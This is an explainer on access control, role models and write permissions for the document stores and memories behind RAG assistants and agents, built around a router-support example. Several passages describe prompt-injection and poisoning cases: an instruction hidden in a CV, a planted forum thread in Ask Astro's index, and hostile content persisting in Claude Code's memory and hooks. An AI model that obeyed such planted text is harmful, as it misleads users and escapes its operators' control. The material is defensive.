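# Role-Based Access Control and Privilege Separation for AI Systems with Shared Knowledge Stores

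## What an AI system stores, and why writing to it matters

In role-based access control, an organisation defines roles, such as editor or administrator, attaches permissions to each one, and assigns people and programs to those roles. In privilege separation, engineers split a system into parts and give each part only the rights its job needs. Both practices predate today's AI systems, but they matter for AI because many such systems answer from a collection of documents, notes or saved memories that several people and programs share. Anyone who can change that collection can change what the system tells its users, and sometimes what it does on their behalf.

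### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its input context is everything it receives for one answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. On its own, a model retains nothing between calls. Changing its weights, the numbers set during training, is a separate process with its own controls.

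A company that wants answers from its own documents therefore usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of retraining a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines RAG as a model paired with a separate retrieval system, which lets people change the system's knowledge "without the need for retraining". A program first cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough for several to fit in the context. A second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An index holds the embeddings. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and copies them into the context. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool uses 800-token chunks, with a 400-token overlap between neighbouring chunks, and adds at most 20 chunks to the context.

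An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a search function or a program that sends email. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies list an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Agent memory consists of entries saved in one session that the agent retrieves in later ones. *MemLineage* (2026) describes two writers that can add entries: the program that hosts the agent, when a user asks it to remember something, and the agent itself, when it treats an observation as worth keeping.

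All of this material ends up in one stream of text, which exposes the model to prompt injection, where it wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction from its operator or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from ever reading input as a command. He doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in line between data and instructions.

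In the CV case, the attacker never had access to the recruiter's system. This is *indirect* prompt injection, which NIST says depends on the attacker being able to modify an outside source that the system will later take in. Anyone who can write entries to a knowledge store can therefore put instructions in front of the model.

### A support assistant

A company that sells home routers might run an AI assistant on its support site. The assistant draws on a shared store of 10,000 articles and on saved notes about past cases. One program, the answering service, takes questions, searches the store and calls the model. Another, the ingestion service, picks up new and changed articles and updates the search index.

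Four kinds of people use the system. Customers ask questions. Support workers take over cases the assistant cannot settle, and read and add case notes. Editors write and revise the articles. Administrators assign roles, write the assistant's standing instructions and choose its settings.

Suppose a customer wants to know whether she can return a router she bought three weeks ago. The search and answer steps below follow the design of Ask Astro, an open-source support chatbot that the security firm Trail of Bits examined in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*.

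1. The customer signs in and types her question. The website passes it to the answering service together with her identity.
2. The answering service has a model reword the question, so that the search also catches articles that use other terms. Ask Astro generates two rewordings.
3. The service computes embeddings for the wordings and asks the index for the closest chunks. It searches the case notes in the same way.
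4. A ranking model sorts the results by relevance, and a filter drops those that have no bearing on the question.
5. The service assembles the context from the standing instructions, the remaining chunks and notes, and the question.
6. The model produces an answer. The returns article gives customers 30 days, so the answer is yes.
7. When the case closes, the answering service saves a short note of what the customer asked and what settled it.

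Only a small part of the store affects any one answer. With OpenAI's default settings, a 2,000-token article yields four chunks, so 10,000 articles of that length yield 40,000. At most 20 of these, the ones that rank highest for the question, reach the model, and the rest have no effect on the answer. One entry that ranks well can therefore influence the answer more than thousands of correct entries that aren't retrieved.

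Now the company shortens its return window from 30 days to 14. An editor signs in to the article system, which confirms her editor role, and she changes the number. The article is correct as soon as she saves it, but the assistant still answers "30 days" because the answering service searches the index and never opens the articles. Customers get the new answer only after the ingestion service fetches the revised article, strips out menus and boilerplate, cuts the text into chunks, obtains an embedding for each, writes the new chunks to the index and deletes the old ones.

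The deletion is easy to get wrong. Each chunk overlaps its neighbour by half, so a sentence in the middle of an article appears in two chunks. If the ingestion service replaces only one of them, both return windows stay in the index. Ask Astro had a cruder version of the problem, because it never checked whether a source still existed. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity because someone could post a false discussion thread on a public forum shortly before an ingestion run and delete it afterwards. The chatbot would keep using the text even though the forum's moderators could no longer find it.

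### What counts as state, and who writes it

The articles are only part of what someone could change. An AI system's state is everything it stores that affects its later behaviour, and different people and programs normally write different parts of it.

| Kind of state | In the support assistant | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The 10,000 articles | Editors |
| Search index | Chunks and their embeddings | The ingestion service |
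| Memories | Notes on past cases | The answering service and support workers |
| System prompt and settings | Standing instructions to the model, choice of model, number of chunks to retrieve | Administrators |
| Tool list | Functions the assistant may call, such as an order lookup, and the keys for them | Administrators |
| Access rules | Who holds which role, and what each role may do | Administrators |

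Ask Astro's documents included the vendor's official manuals, Stack Overflow threads, GitHub comments and code that users had submitted to a registry. The system skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below but otherwise treated community posts the same as the manuals, so in practice anyone with a forum account could write to its store.

The kinds of state also differ in how much one change affects. A false article distorts answers on its own subject, while a changed system prompt affects every answer because the service includes it in every context, usually ahead of the other input. A changed access rule may not alter any answers immediately, but it determines who can make the next change, so access rules should have the tightest control of anything in the table.

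Agents that run for months accumulate more than this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds open tasks, triggers (stored conditions under which an agent acts without being asked), login tokens and records of consent. It also treats permissions and provenance (the record of where an entry came from) as information that should stay attached to every entry, not as another kind of memory. Most systems save little besides the text. In the paper's account, a complete entry holds a value, the authority behind it, the users and tasks it applies to, whether anyone may revise it, its source, a way to undo its effects, whether it is only evidence or something the agent can execute, and a timestamp.

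Research has the same gap. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 72 dealt with what permits a stored entry to influence an action, and 27 offered a way to roll state back. The survey doesn't cover the whole literature, and it counts papers rather than deployed products. Still, researchers have put far more work into saving and finding entries than into deciding which ones should influence actions.

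### Who may read and who may change

When the editor signed in, the article system established who she was (authentication) and separately decided whether she was allowed to revise the article (authorisation). The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web-security guidance, stresses that passing the first test does not imply passing the second. A customer with a valid password is also authenticated, but she should not be able to edit the returns policy. The definitions under NIST's *authorization* glossary entry include both the right itself and the decision to allow a request, so using "permission" for the right and "authorisation check" for the decision helps avoid confusion.

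The operation matters as much as the identity of whoever performs it. Confidentiality concerns who may read something, and integrity concerns who may change it. These are separate requirements. The returns article is public, so it needs no confidentiality, but its integrity matters to every customer who relies on it. If a customer reads another customer's case notes, the company has a breach of confidentiality even though everything in the store remains accurate. Deletion also affects availability, because nobody can use a deleted article.

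One bug found in the Ask Astro audit was a serious threat to confidentiality but not to integrity. A flaw in the software that Ask Astro used to query its database let an attacker insert extra commands into a search. If a company kept public and internal documents in the same database, the attacker could read the internal ones through the public chatbot. But the attacker could not alter any entries, whether or not anyone detected the attack, because the query language had no write operation.

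Commercial products already let developers limit an agent to reading a store, though the default may be permissive. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, an agent's session has both read and write access to an attached memory store unless the developer selects read-only. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a more careful arrangement, with a read-only store for the whole organisation and writable stores for individual users. The router company could similarly give its answering service read-only access to the articles and write access only to the case notes.

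### Why a bad write differs from a bad answer

Language models make mistakes even when their sources are correct. If the model misreads the returns article and tells one customer that she has 60 days to return an item, the next customer will probably still get the right answer. If the article itself has the wrong number, the model can report it accurately and still misinform everyone who asks. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 questions a day and one in fifty concerns returns. The false entry would produce 20 wrong answers a day, or 600 in a month. A more accurate model would not obviously help, since it would report the false entry more faithfully.

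Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the difference into two equations. At step $t$ an agent receives an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, after which it updates its memory $M$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $R$ is retrieval from memory, and $g_t$ represents the agent's current goals. $U$ writes to memory and tidies it, using feedback from the environment ($o_t$) and any signal of success ($r_t$). An error in the model at step $t$ spoils $a_t$, but an error in $M_t$ remains available to every later step until $U$ removes it. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

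The same persistence occurs in practice. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), written by one of the Cisco researchers who studied Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, describes one case. A developer copied a code repository and approved the agent's routine suggestion to install the packages it needed. The installation put hostile content into the agent's hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as it works, and into its saved memory, through which the content reached the system prompt. The content then influenced later sessions in unrelated projects and survived a restart of the machine. Checking the developer's next request for suspicious text would not have helped, because the hostile text was already part of the agent's state. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which closed that route to the most trusted layer.

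That case involved one developer's machine, but a shared store has other readers. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists propagation, along with persistence and statefulness, as the properties that distinguish writable memory from ordinary input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how propagation happens between agents. One compromised agent writes to a memory bank that its peers also read, and its failure spreads to all of them.

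A bad write can also spread from one part of the store to another. In Du's second equation, the agent's action $a_t$ feeds the memory update, so a wrong answer becomes a bad write whenever the system saves it. The router company's assistant saves its answer each time it closes a case. If the returns article states the wrong return window and goes uncorrected for a month, the answering service may save hundreds of notes recording that false window as the answer that settled the case. When an editor then corrects the article, the notes remain in the store, and later searches can still find them.

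## What web-application security guidance requires

The support assistant's articles, case notes and index sit behind web services, so web developers' rules for who may change a database also apply to them. OWASP publishes a widely used set of these rules and has extended them to agent memory and to vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings.

### Rules for any web application

OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* directs developers to list the types of user, the resources, and the operations, such as read, write and update, at the design stage. For each combination of user type and resource, they then decide which operations are necessary. The support assistant has six kinds of principal (a person, service or agent whose identity a request carries), four of them people and two of them services, and they act on six kinds of state. Counting create, read, update and delete separately,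 the router company has 144 yes-or-no decisions to make.

Only seven of the 36 pairings of a principal with a kind of state involve writing in normal use. For example, editors write to articles, and the ingestion service writes to the index. The company can refuse every write in the other 29 pairings.

The running system then has to match those decisions. Eight of the cheat sheet's rules matter most for this.

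| Rule | Web failure it prevents | Counterpart in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: give each principal only what its job needs | A sales representative can open payroll data | The answering service can read articles but cannot edit them |
| Deny by default: refuse whatever no rule allows | A new page is open to everyone because nobody wrote a rule for it | A new bulk-import route refuses all writes until an administrator allows the ingestion service to use it |
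| Check every request | An attacker finds the one page where the developer forgot the check | The service checks a support worker's permission each time she saves a note, as well as when she signs in |
| Check on the server | A user gets round a check that runs in her own browser | The article system refuses a customer's edit even if she sends it without using the website |
| Check the specific object | A user changes the account number in a web address and sees a stranger's transactions | A customer can read the notes on her own case and no others |
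| Fail safely | The check crashes and the application carries on as if the user had passed | If the service cannot look up a role, it saves nothing |
| Log | Nobody can find out who changed a record | The log links every change to an article with the editor who made it |
| Test | A small configuration error gives access to the wrong people, and nobody notices | An automated test signs in as a customer, tries to edit the returns article and expects a refusal |

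Some of these rules, such as the check on the specific object, need more thought in an AI system than in an ordinary website. In OWASP's example, a bank customer changes the account number at the end of a URL from 901 to 523. Even if the numbers are hard to guess, the bank still has to check whether the account belongs to her. Roles alone handle this badly because every customer has the same role, which is one reason OWASP prefers access rules based on attributes and relationships. In the support assistant, the customer asks a question instead of supplying a number, and the search picks the notes with the closest embeddings, regardless of whom they concern. The service therefore has to check her access to every note the search might return.

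Access checks have to run on the server, in code outside the model. Developers cannot rely on a check in the browser, because the user controls the browser. They cannot rely on the model either, because prompt injection can override a line in the system prompt that tells it to save notes only on the current customer's case. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go.

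Deny by default applies to products a company buys as well as code it writes. OWASP advises developers to set access rules explicitly, because a supplier's defaults may be wrong for the application and can change without the developer noticing. This advice matters for Anthropic's memory stores, which are writable by default.

OWASP recommends that an application's access rules also cover its static files wherever possible, but these files are easy to overlook. If the ingestion service collects articles from a folder in cloud storage, anyone who can write to that folder can change the index, however strictly the article system limits who can edit. OWASP also recommends regular reviews for "privilege creep", in which people gradually accumulate rights beyond those in the original design. For example, an editor who moves to the sales team may keep her right to change the returns policy for years.

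### Broken access control

Broken access control is a flaw that lets someone do things in an application that they have no permission to do. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks it first, as did the 2021 edition. In OWASP's test data on more than 2.8 million applications, an average of 3.73% of those tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category. Cryptographic failures were slightly more common, at 3.80%, but rank fourth. The ranking also takes into account how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage they can do.

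The 3.73% figure probably understates the problem. OWASP says its data largely reflect what the industry can test automatically, and access control is hard to test that way. A scanner can detect an outdated encryption method in any application, but it cannot determine that a particular company allows support workers, but not customers, to add case notes. The figure also counts affected applications rather than flaws, so an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four.

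Two other entries in the list support rules from the cheat sheet. *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions*, new in 2025, includes "failing open", where a system grants access after an error instead of refusing it. OWASP also added alerting to the title of the logging entry because logs do little to reveal an attack if nobody acts on them.

OWASP has a separate list for APIs, which let programs use one another's functions. Two failures from the list's 2023 edition matter most for a knowledge store.

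*Broken object-level authorisation* (API1:2023) means that a service acts on the object identified in a request without checking the user's right to that object. OWASP recommends considering this check in every function that uses an ID from the user to access a data source. Suppose the router company lets customers comment on their own cases, and a customer submits a comment with a stranger's case number. The service confirms that she has signed in and that customers may comment, then saves her comment without checking that the case is hers. The assistant may later retrieve it as part of the stranger's history.

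*Broken function-level authorisation* (API5:2023) means a user can call a function reserved for someone else. The Art of Service's *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a compliance guide, mentions users who gain a higher role's powers by switching to a different web address or HTTP method. The method is the part of a web request that specifies the operation, such as GET for reading or DELETE for removing. If the article system checks roles only for edits made through its editing page, a customer who can read an article may be able to delete it by sending a DELETE request to the same address. A customer who reaches the function for rebuilding the index could erase all 40,000 chunks with one request.

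The research organisation RAND lists both failures among the threats that companies can reduce by restricting an AI model's interface to authorised users. In both examples above, however, the attacker is a customer who is authorised to use the interface, so the company also needs checks on each object and function.

Developers who want something more exact than a list of risks can use OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of requirements for web applications. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 5.0 has 17 chapters and three cumulative levels, so an application at level 3 must also meet everything in levels 1 and 2. OWASP's *V8*, the chapter on authorisation, first requires developers to document their authorisation rules, including the factors and circumstances that each decision depends on. The chapter applies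 to servers and other client programs as well as to human users, so its requirements cover the ingestion service as well as editors. For the router company, the core of this document would be its 144 decisions. Without a record of them, a tester who finds that support workers can edit articles cannot tell whether the company intended this.

### From web applications to AI systems

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications addresses knowledge stores in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, which recommends fine-grained access controls, strict partitions between groups of users, and labels that determine who can see each item. The entry moved down to ninth place in the 2026 edition with its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

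The entry is more specific about reading than about writing. In its access-control scenario, two groups share a vector database, and one group's query returns the other's data. It also recommends tamper-proof logs, but only of retrieval. If someone changes the return window to 60 days, a retrieval log will help the company find the customers who received the wrong answer, but it won't show who made the change.

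The entry recommends guarding against bad content by checking documents before they enter the store and accepting data "only from trusted and verified sources". It also suggests text-extraction tools that can detect hidden text, like the line in the recruiter's CV. These tools will not detect an error in an article that plainly states the wrong return window. The rule about trusted sources is also difficult to apply to case notes, because their purpose is to record what customers said.

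OWASP fills the gap in logging in another document, *2. Input threats*, which is part of its AI Exchange guide. It suggests recording, for each write to agent memory, the source, the agent or session that wrote it, the time, the part of memory affected, and a hash or summary of the content. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. With such a log, the router company could find every note that one faulty session wrote.

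An older version of the OWASP AI Exchange also advises developers to treat a retrieval store "just like training data". The comparison is useful because a company that trained its own model would want to know where the data came from. But a company can freeze a training set after checking it, whereas the assistant adds a note to the store every time a case closes.

OWASP's list for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, the entry covers attackers who plant false knowledge or hidden triggers in a knowledge store or an agent's memory or context, which can affect other sessions and agents.

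Defences against ASI06 concentrate much more on writing. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists five:

- checking content when an agent writes it
- separating memory by user and by tenant (a customer organisation that shares the service with others)
- scoring entries by their provenance
- letting unverified entries expire
- asking a person to review high-risk retrievals

PointGuard AI sells a product that inspects memory writes, so it has an interest in the first of these. Its own account of the threat includes slow drift, in which many small changes add up to a false picture. Inspecting writes one at a time could miss all of these changes. Separating memory would still limit the damage, because it doesn't depend on recognising bad content. A false note in one customer's partition could not affect answers to anyone else.

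Advice of this kind leaves a lot to interpretation. OWASP wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* to leave less. Version 1.0, modeled on ASVS, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapter 5 on access control and identity, and chapter 8 on memory, embeddings and vector databases. Level 1 is for every AI application, level 2 for systems that face customers or handle personal data, and level 3 for uses such as critical infrastructure. The router company's assistant would need level 2.

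Each requirement has a number, and an auditor should be able to verify it. Requirement C9.4.3, for instance, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check this by comparing the dates on the agent's credentials with the schedule. Replacing credentials regularly limits how long a thief could use a stolen one to write to the store.

An earlier draft standard for language-model applications covers writing to storage as well as reading from it. In its chapter *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, requirement 4.2 applies at all three levels. Developers must separate users' data in long-term storage so that nobody can retrieve another user's data or "inject false records for other users". Requirement 4.4, also at every level, calls for authentication of anyone who uses an external store such as a vector database. A tester can check 4.2 by signing in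 to one account and trying to add a record to another. Shared content such as the returns article also needs a rule about who may edit it, because all customers depend on the same copy and separating users' data does not protect it.

### Controls for managed vector stores

Many companies rent a vector store from a cloud provider instead of running their own. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in financial services, publishes a catalogue of controls for these managed stores. The catalogue has six controls specific to vector stores and imports 11 general ones.

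| FINOS control | What it requires | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| CN01 | Check the structure and numbers of each embedding before indexing it | Writing |
| CN02 | Let only privileged identities create, delete, replace or redirect an index | Writing |
| CN03 | Apply document-level and field-level access rules on every query path | Reading |
| CN07 | Let clients insist on exact search where accuracy is critical | Reading |
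| CN08 | Never return stored embeddings to clients that send queries | Reading |
| CN09 | Use only approved models to compute embeddings | Both |

CN02 protects against changes to a whole index. Services often find an index through an alias, a fixed name that an administrator can point at a new version. Someone who can redirect the alias can replace the assistant's entire knowledge without editing an article. The control addresses a threat that FINOS calls index corruption or downgrade. An older version of the control, FINOS's *Enforce Role-Based Index Lifecycle Management*, explicitly covered rolling an index back. In the support assistant, a rollback to last month's index would bring back the 30-day return window, and every chunk in that index would once have been correct.

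CN01 is weaker than it might appear. A store can check that an embedding has the right length and that its values are in the expected range, but a false article produces an embedding that passes both tests. In its list of threats to multi-agent systems, FINOS itself warns that tampering with embeddings is hard to detect because they are dense lists of numbers.

The larger gap is that CN03 has no equivalent for writing, so none of the six vector controls requires a document-level check when a service adds or changes a chunk. A company could satisfy all six and still let any program with access to ingestion overwrite the chunks of any article. The general controls help keep out untrusted parties. They also include logging all access and changes, protecting those logs, and raising an alert when someone alters a protective setting, but these measures mostly help a company discover a bad write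 afterward.

### Tests and evidence

Some of this guidance is much easier to test than the rest. To test deny by default, developers call a new function that has no access rule and check that the service refuses. They cannot test for "trusted and verified sources" in this way until the company decides what makes a source trusted. Even for the easier rules, OWASP warns that automated tests catch only the simpler flaws and cannot replace a skilled human tester. With a language model, a test can confirm that the answering service is unable to edit articles, but not that the model will never put hostile text into a case note, which the service is allowed to write. For each requirement, the research wiki that accompanies AISVS describes how to verify compliance, which questions remain open, and how mature the available tools are.

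The guidance rests mostly on expert judgement. For example, during the drafting of ASVS 5.0, EnigmaRosa (2024), in *Padding out chapter 4 (access control)*, described the existing chapter as bare-bones and proposed 13 new requirements. EnigmaRosa and Jim Manico, the founder of AISVS, had taken the requirements they thought necessary from a NIST standard on attribute-based access control. This is a sensible way to write a checklist, and open discussion lets other specialists object, but neither measures how many attacks each requirement would stop.

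OWASP has started to compare expert opinion with records of real failures. For the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, it gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, Invicti reports. The community vote still carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the incident count would be just as low if experts overrated the risk, or if companies rarely noticed or reported these attacks.

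Incident counts also cannot measure how well a defence works. That requires running the same attacks against a system with the defence and one without it. The basic rules hardly need such a test, because if the article system rejects every edit from a customer's account, customers cannot edit articles through it. The newer recommendations, such as scoring provenance, expiring old notes and screening content, do need testing, and expert agreement is a poor substitute, because their benefit depends on what attackers try and how the model responds.

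## Roles and permissions for people, services and agents

The router company has to record who may edit articles before the article system can refuse a customer's edit. Assigning permissions to roles saves the company from keeping a separate list for every employee and revising the lists each time someone joins, leaves or changes jobs. NIST's *RBAC Library* traces the formal model of role-based access control to Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992).

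### The role model

In 1992 the best-known US security standard offered two kinds of access control. Mandatory control compares a document's label with the reader's clearance, as the military does with secret files. Discretionary control lets whoever controls a file decide who else may use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that discretionary control was wrong for many companies and civilian agencies, because employees there do not own the information they work with. A hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, for example, but the doctor may not pass that right on to a nurse. They also thought integrity mattered more than secrecy in these organizations, where the main question was "who can perform what acts on what information". That question suits a knowledge store that many people read and few should change.

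*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) separated a base model from two optional additions, role hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) turned this into a draft standard, which a US standards body adopted in 2004.

The base model has four sets:

- users, $U$
- roles, $R$
- permissions, $P$, each of which pairs an operation with an object, such as (update, returns article)
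- sessions, $S$, each of which belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of her roles for it

Two relations connect these sets. $UA \subseteq U \times R$ records which users hold which roles, and $PA \subseteq P \times R$ records which permissions belong to which roles. A user can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. If $\text{roles}(s)$ is the set of roles active in session $s$, the access rule is

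$$\text{allow}(s, op, ob) \iff \exists\, r \in \text{roles}(s) : \big((op, ob),\, r\big) \in PA$$

The system allows an operation on an object if at least one role active in the session includes that permission. When an editor saves the returns article, the article system accepts the change because the editor role is active in her session and includes the permission (update, returns article). It would reject the same change from a customer, because no role in a customer's session includes that permission. Permissions in this model can only allow operations, so the system denies everything else by default.

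Sessions help with least privilege. An employee who is both an editor and an administrator can leave the administrator role inactive while she edits, so a mistake in that session can damage articles but not access rules.

A role hierarchy saves repetition. If $r_1 \succeq r_2$ means that role $r_1$ inherits every permission of role $r_2$, the access rule becomes

$$\text{allow}(s, op, ob) \iff \exists\, r \in \text{roles}(s),\ \exists\, r' \preceq r : \big((op, ob),\, r'\big) \in PA$$

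The head of support could then inherit all of a support worker's permissions and have a few more. But seniority is a poor reason to grant write access. If the managing director's role inherits from every role below it, anyone who steals her password can change the whole store. Sandhu and colleagues describe private roles, whose permissions more senior roles don't inherit. In their example, test engineers use one to hide unfinished work from their project supervisor.

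### Separation of duty

Separation of duty means that no one can complete a sensitive task alone. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, one employee initiates a payment and another authorises it, so fraud requires two people to collude. The router company could do the same with its articles by creating an author role for drafting changes and an approver role for publishing them.

The 2001 proposal defines a static and a dynamic version. Each takes a set of conflicting roles $C$ and a number $n \geq 2$:

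$$\text{static:}\quad |\{r \in C : (u, r) \in UA\}| < n \quad \text{for every user } u$$

$$\text{dynamic:}\quad |C \cap \text{roles}(s)| < n \quad \text{for every session } s$$

With $C = \{\text{author}, \text{approver}\}$ and $n = 2$, the static rule prevents anyone from holding both roles. In a company with two editors, one could only write and the other could only approve, and publishing would stop whenever either was on holiday. Ferraiolo and Kuhn warned that static rules can cost a business more than the losses they prevent.

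The dynamic rule lets one person hold both the editor and approver roles as long as she never has both active in one session. That is too loose for articles, because she could draft a false return window, sign out, sign in again as an approver and publish it.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version of dynamic separation closes this gap. An employee may hold both roles but cannot authorise a payment she initiated. To enforce this, the system has to compare the approver's identity with the author's name on the draft, as well as check roles.

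Separation can also fail when everyone appears to follow the rule. If one person has two accounts, the system treats her as two users, as Sandhu and colleagues point out. An administrator might also add the publishing permission to the author role by mistake, so Sandhu and colleagues suggest a further constraint against assigning the same permission to both roles. A senior role that inherits from both author and approver also combines their powers. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to accept this, but the 2001 proposal forbids it because its rule covers inherited roles as well as assigned ones.

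### The support assistant's permission matrix

The 1996 and 2001 papers both define a user as a human being for simplicity, but add that the definition could include autonomous agents. The support assistant needs the wider definition because two of its principals are services. Suppose the company also adds a review agent, which reads closed cases, looks for articles that led to wrong answers, and drafts corrections. At the same time, the company stops letting editors change published articles alone.

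In the matrix below, proposing means submitting a draft, which stays out of the search index. Approving a draft publishes it. Updating includes adding new entries.

| Principal | Read | Propose | Approve | Update | Delete | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Published articles; notes on her own cases | No | No | No | No | No |
| Support worker | Published articles; notes on her assigned cases | Article changes | No | Notes on her assigned cases | Notes on her assigned cases | No |
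| Editor | Articles and drafts | Article changes and withdrawals | Drafts by anyone else | Her own drafts | Her own drafts | No |
| Administrator | Settings, access rules and logs | No | No | No | No | Roles, access rules, system prompt, settings, tool list |
| Answering service | Search index; notes the current customer may see | No | No | New notes on the current case | No | No |
| Ingestion service | Published articles | No | No | Search index | Outdated chunks | No |
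| Review agent | Published articles; notes on closed cases | Article changes | No | No | No | No |

Customers are the query-only principals here, and the five refusals in their row keep them from changing state directly. The refusals under "Update" and "Delete" protect existing entries. Those under "Propose" and "Approve" keep customers out of the publishing process, and the one under "Administer" keeps them from making themselves editors and bypassing the other four.

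A customer can still influence what the answering service writes, because the service saves a note on her case and she supplied half the conversation. Its "Update" cell limits the damage by allowing the service to add a note to the current case but not to rewrite older notes, articles or the index. Ferraiolo and Kuhn make a similar distinction in their hospital example, where a doctor can add an entry to a patient's treatment record but has no general right to modify it.

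Administrators cannot edit articles under the matrix, but their row is the most powerful because an administrator could assign herself the editor role and, with a colleague's approval or a second account, publish whatever she liked. Sandhu and colleagues keep administrative permissions in separate administrative roles. They also suggest making these roles mutually exclusive with ordinary ones, so that people who manage access cannot also use the permissions they control. For the router company, that means a static rule with $C = \{\text{administrator}, \text{editor}\}$.

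The matrix also leaves out the order of events. An editor may approve drafts, but the role model doesn't require approval before publication. Sandhu and colleagues regard sequences of operations as outside the scope of role-based control, so the article system's workflow has to enforce the order.

### What roles save and when they multiply

Suppose the company grows to 200 employees who need 30 permissions each. If administrators grant these directly, they have $200 \times 30 = 6{,}000$ entries to maintain. With five roles of 30 permissions and one role per person, they have 200 role assignments and $5 \times 30 = 150$ permission assignments, for a total of 350 entries.

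Changes also take less work. When an editor moves to the sales team, an administrator removes one role and adds another. With direct grants, the move could take 60 changes, and any old permission the administrator forgot to remove would remain as privilege creep.

The number of entries that roles save depends on many people doing the same job. If each of $n$ people has one of $k$ roles, and each role has $p$ permissions, roles require $n + kp$ entries and direct grants require $np$. With 200 people and 30 permissions per role, roles require more entries than direct grants once there are 194 roles.

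Large organisations easily exceed that number. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that a large system can have hundreds or thousands of roles. Suppose the firm that built the support assistant sells it to 40 companies, each a tenant with staff in four regions. If the five job functions need separate permissions for each tenant and region, the firm must define $5 \times 40 \times 4 = 800$ roles. At 30 permissions each, that makes 24,000 permission assignments before the firm assigns anyone a role. A hierarchy helps little, because the right to edit one tenant's articles is a separate permission from the right to edit another's.

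This growth is known as role explosion. OWASP notes that it can slow an application down. Some applications send a user's roles in a size-limited header with each request, and a long list may not fit. The application can look up the roles instead, but this delays every request. *Permit* (2026) finds the same weakness in rule-based access control for language models, where overhead grows with the number of roles, permission levels and subject areas. It proposes instead changing the model's internal representations according to the user's permissions.

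### Attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the user, the object and the circumstances. The firm with 40 tenants could use one rule to decide whether user $u$ may propose a change to article $a$:

$$\text{propose}(u, a) \iff \text{job}(u) = \text{editor} \,\wedge\, \text{tenant}(u) = \text{tenant}(a) \,\wedge\, \text{region}(u) = \text{region}(a)$$

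This rule replaces 160 editor roles, one for each combination of tenant and region. A new tenant needs no new rule as long as someone labels its staff and articles correctly.

Relationship-based access control decides from the links between users and objects, which the system stores as a graph. In the support assistant, a support worker $u$ may update a note $m$ if she is assigned to the case $c$ that the note belongs to:

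$$\text{update}(u, m) \iff \exists\, c : \text{assigned}(u, c) \,\wedge\, \text{belongs}(m, c)$$

Links can also pass through folders. In a RAG example from the documentation for OpenFGA, an authorisation system, Anne owns an engineering folder and Beth is one of its viewers, so both can read every document in it. Carl has a direct link to the product roadmap and can read nothing else. This example covers only reading. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* includes a short schema that also covers writing, in which a document's readers and writers can both read it but only writers can change it.

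OWASP prefers attributes and relationships to roles partly because they are better suited to checking access to a specific object. Attributes can also take account of the time of day, the user's location, or whether she has finished her mandatory training, and they suit services that several organisations share. With roles, developers often end up checking for a chain of them in the code ("superuser or admin or account manager") and can easily leave one out. OWASP concedes that roles are often simpler to set up, but says this advantage disappears as the system grows.

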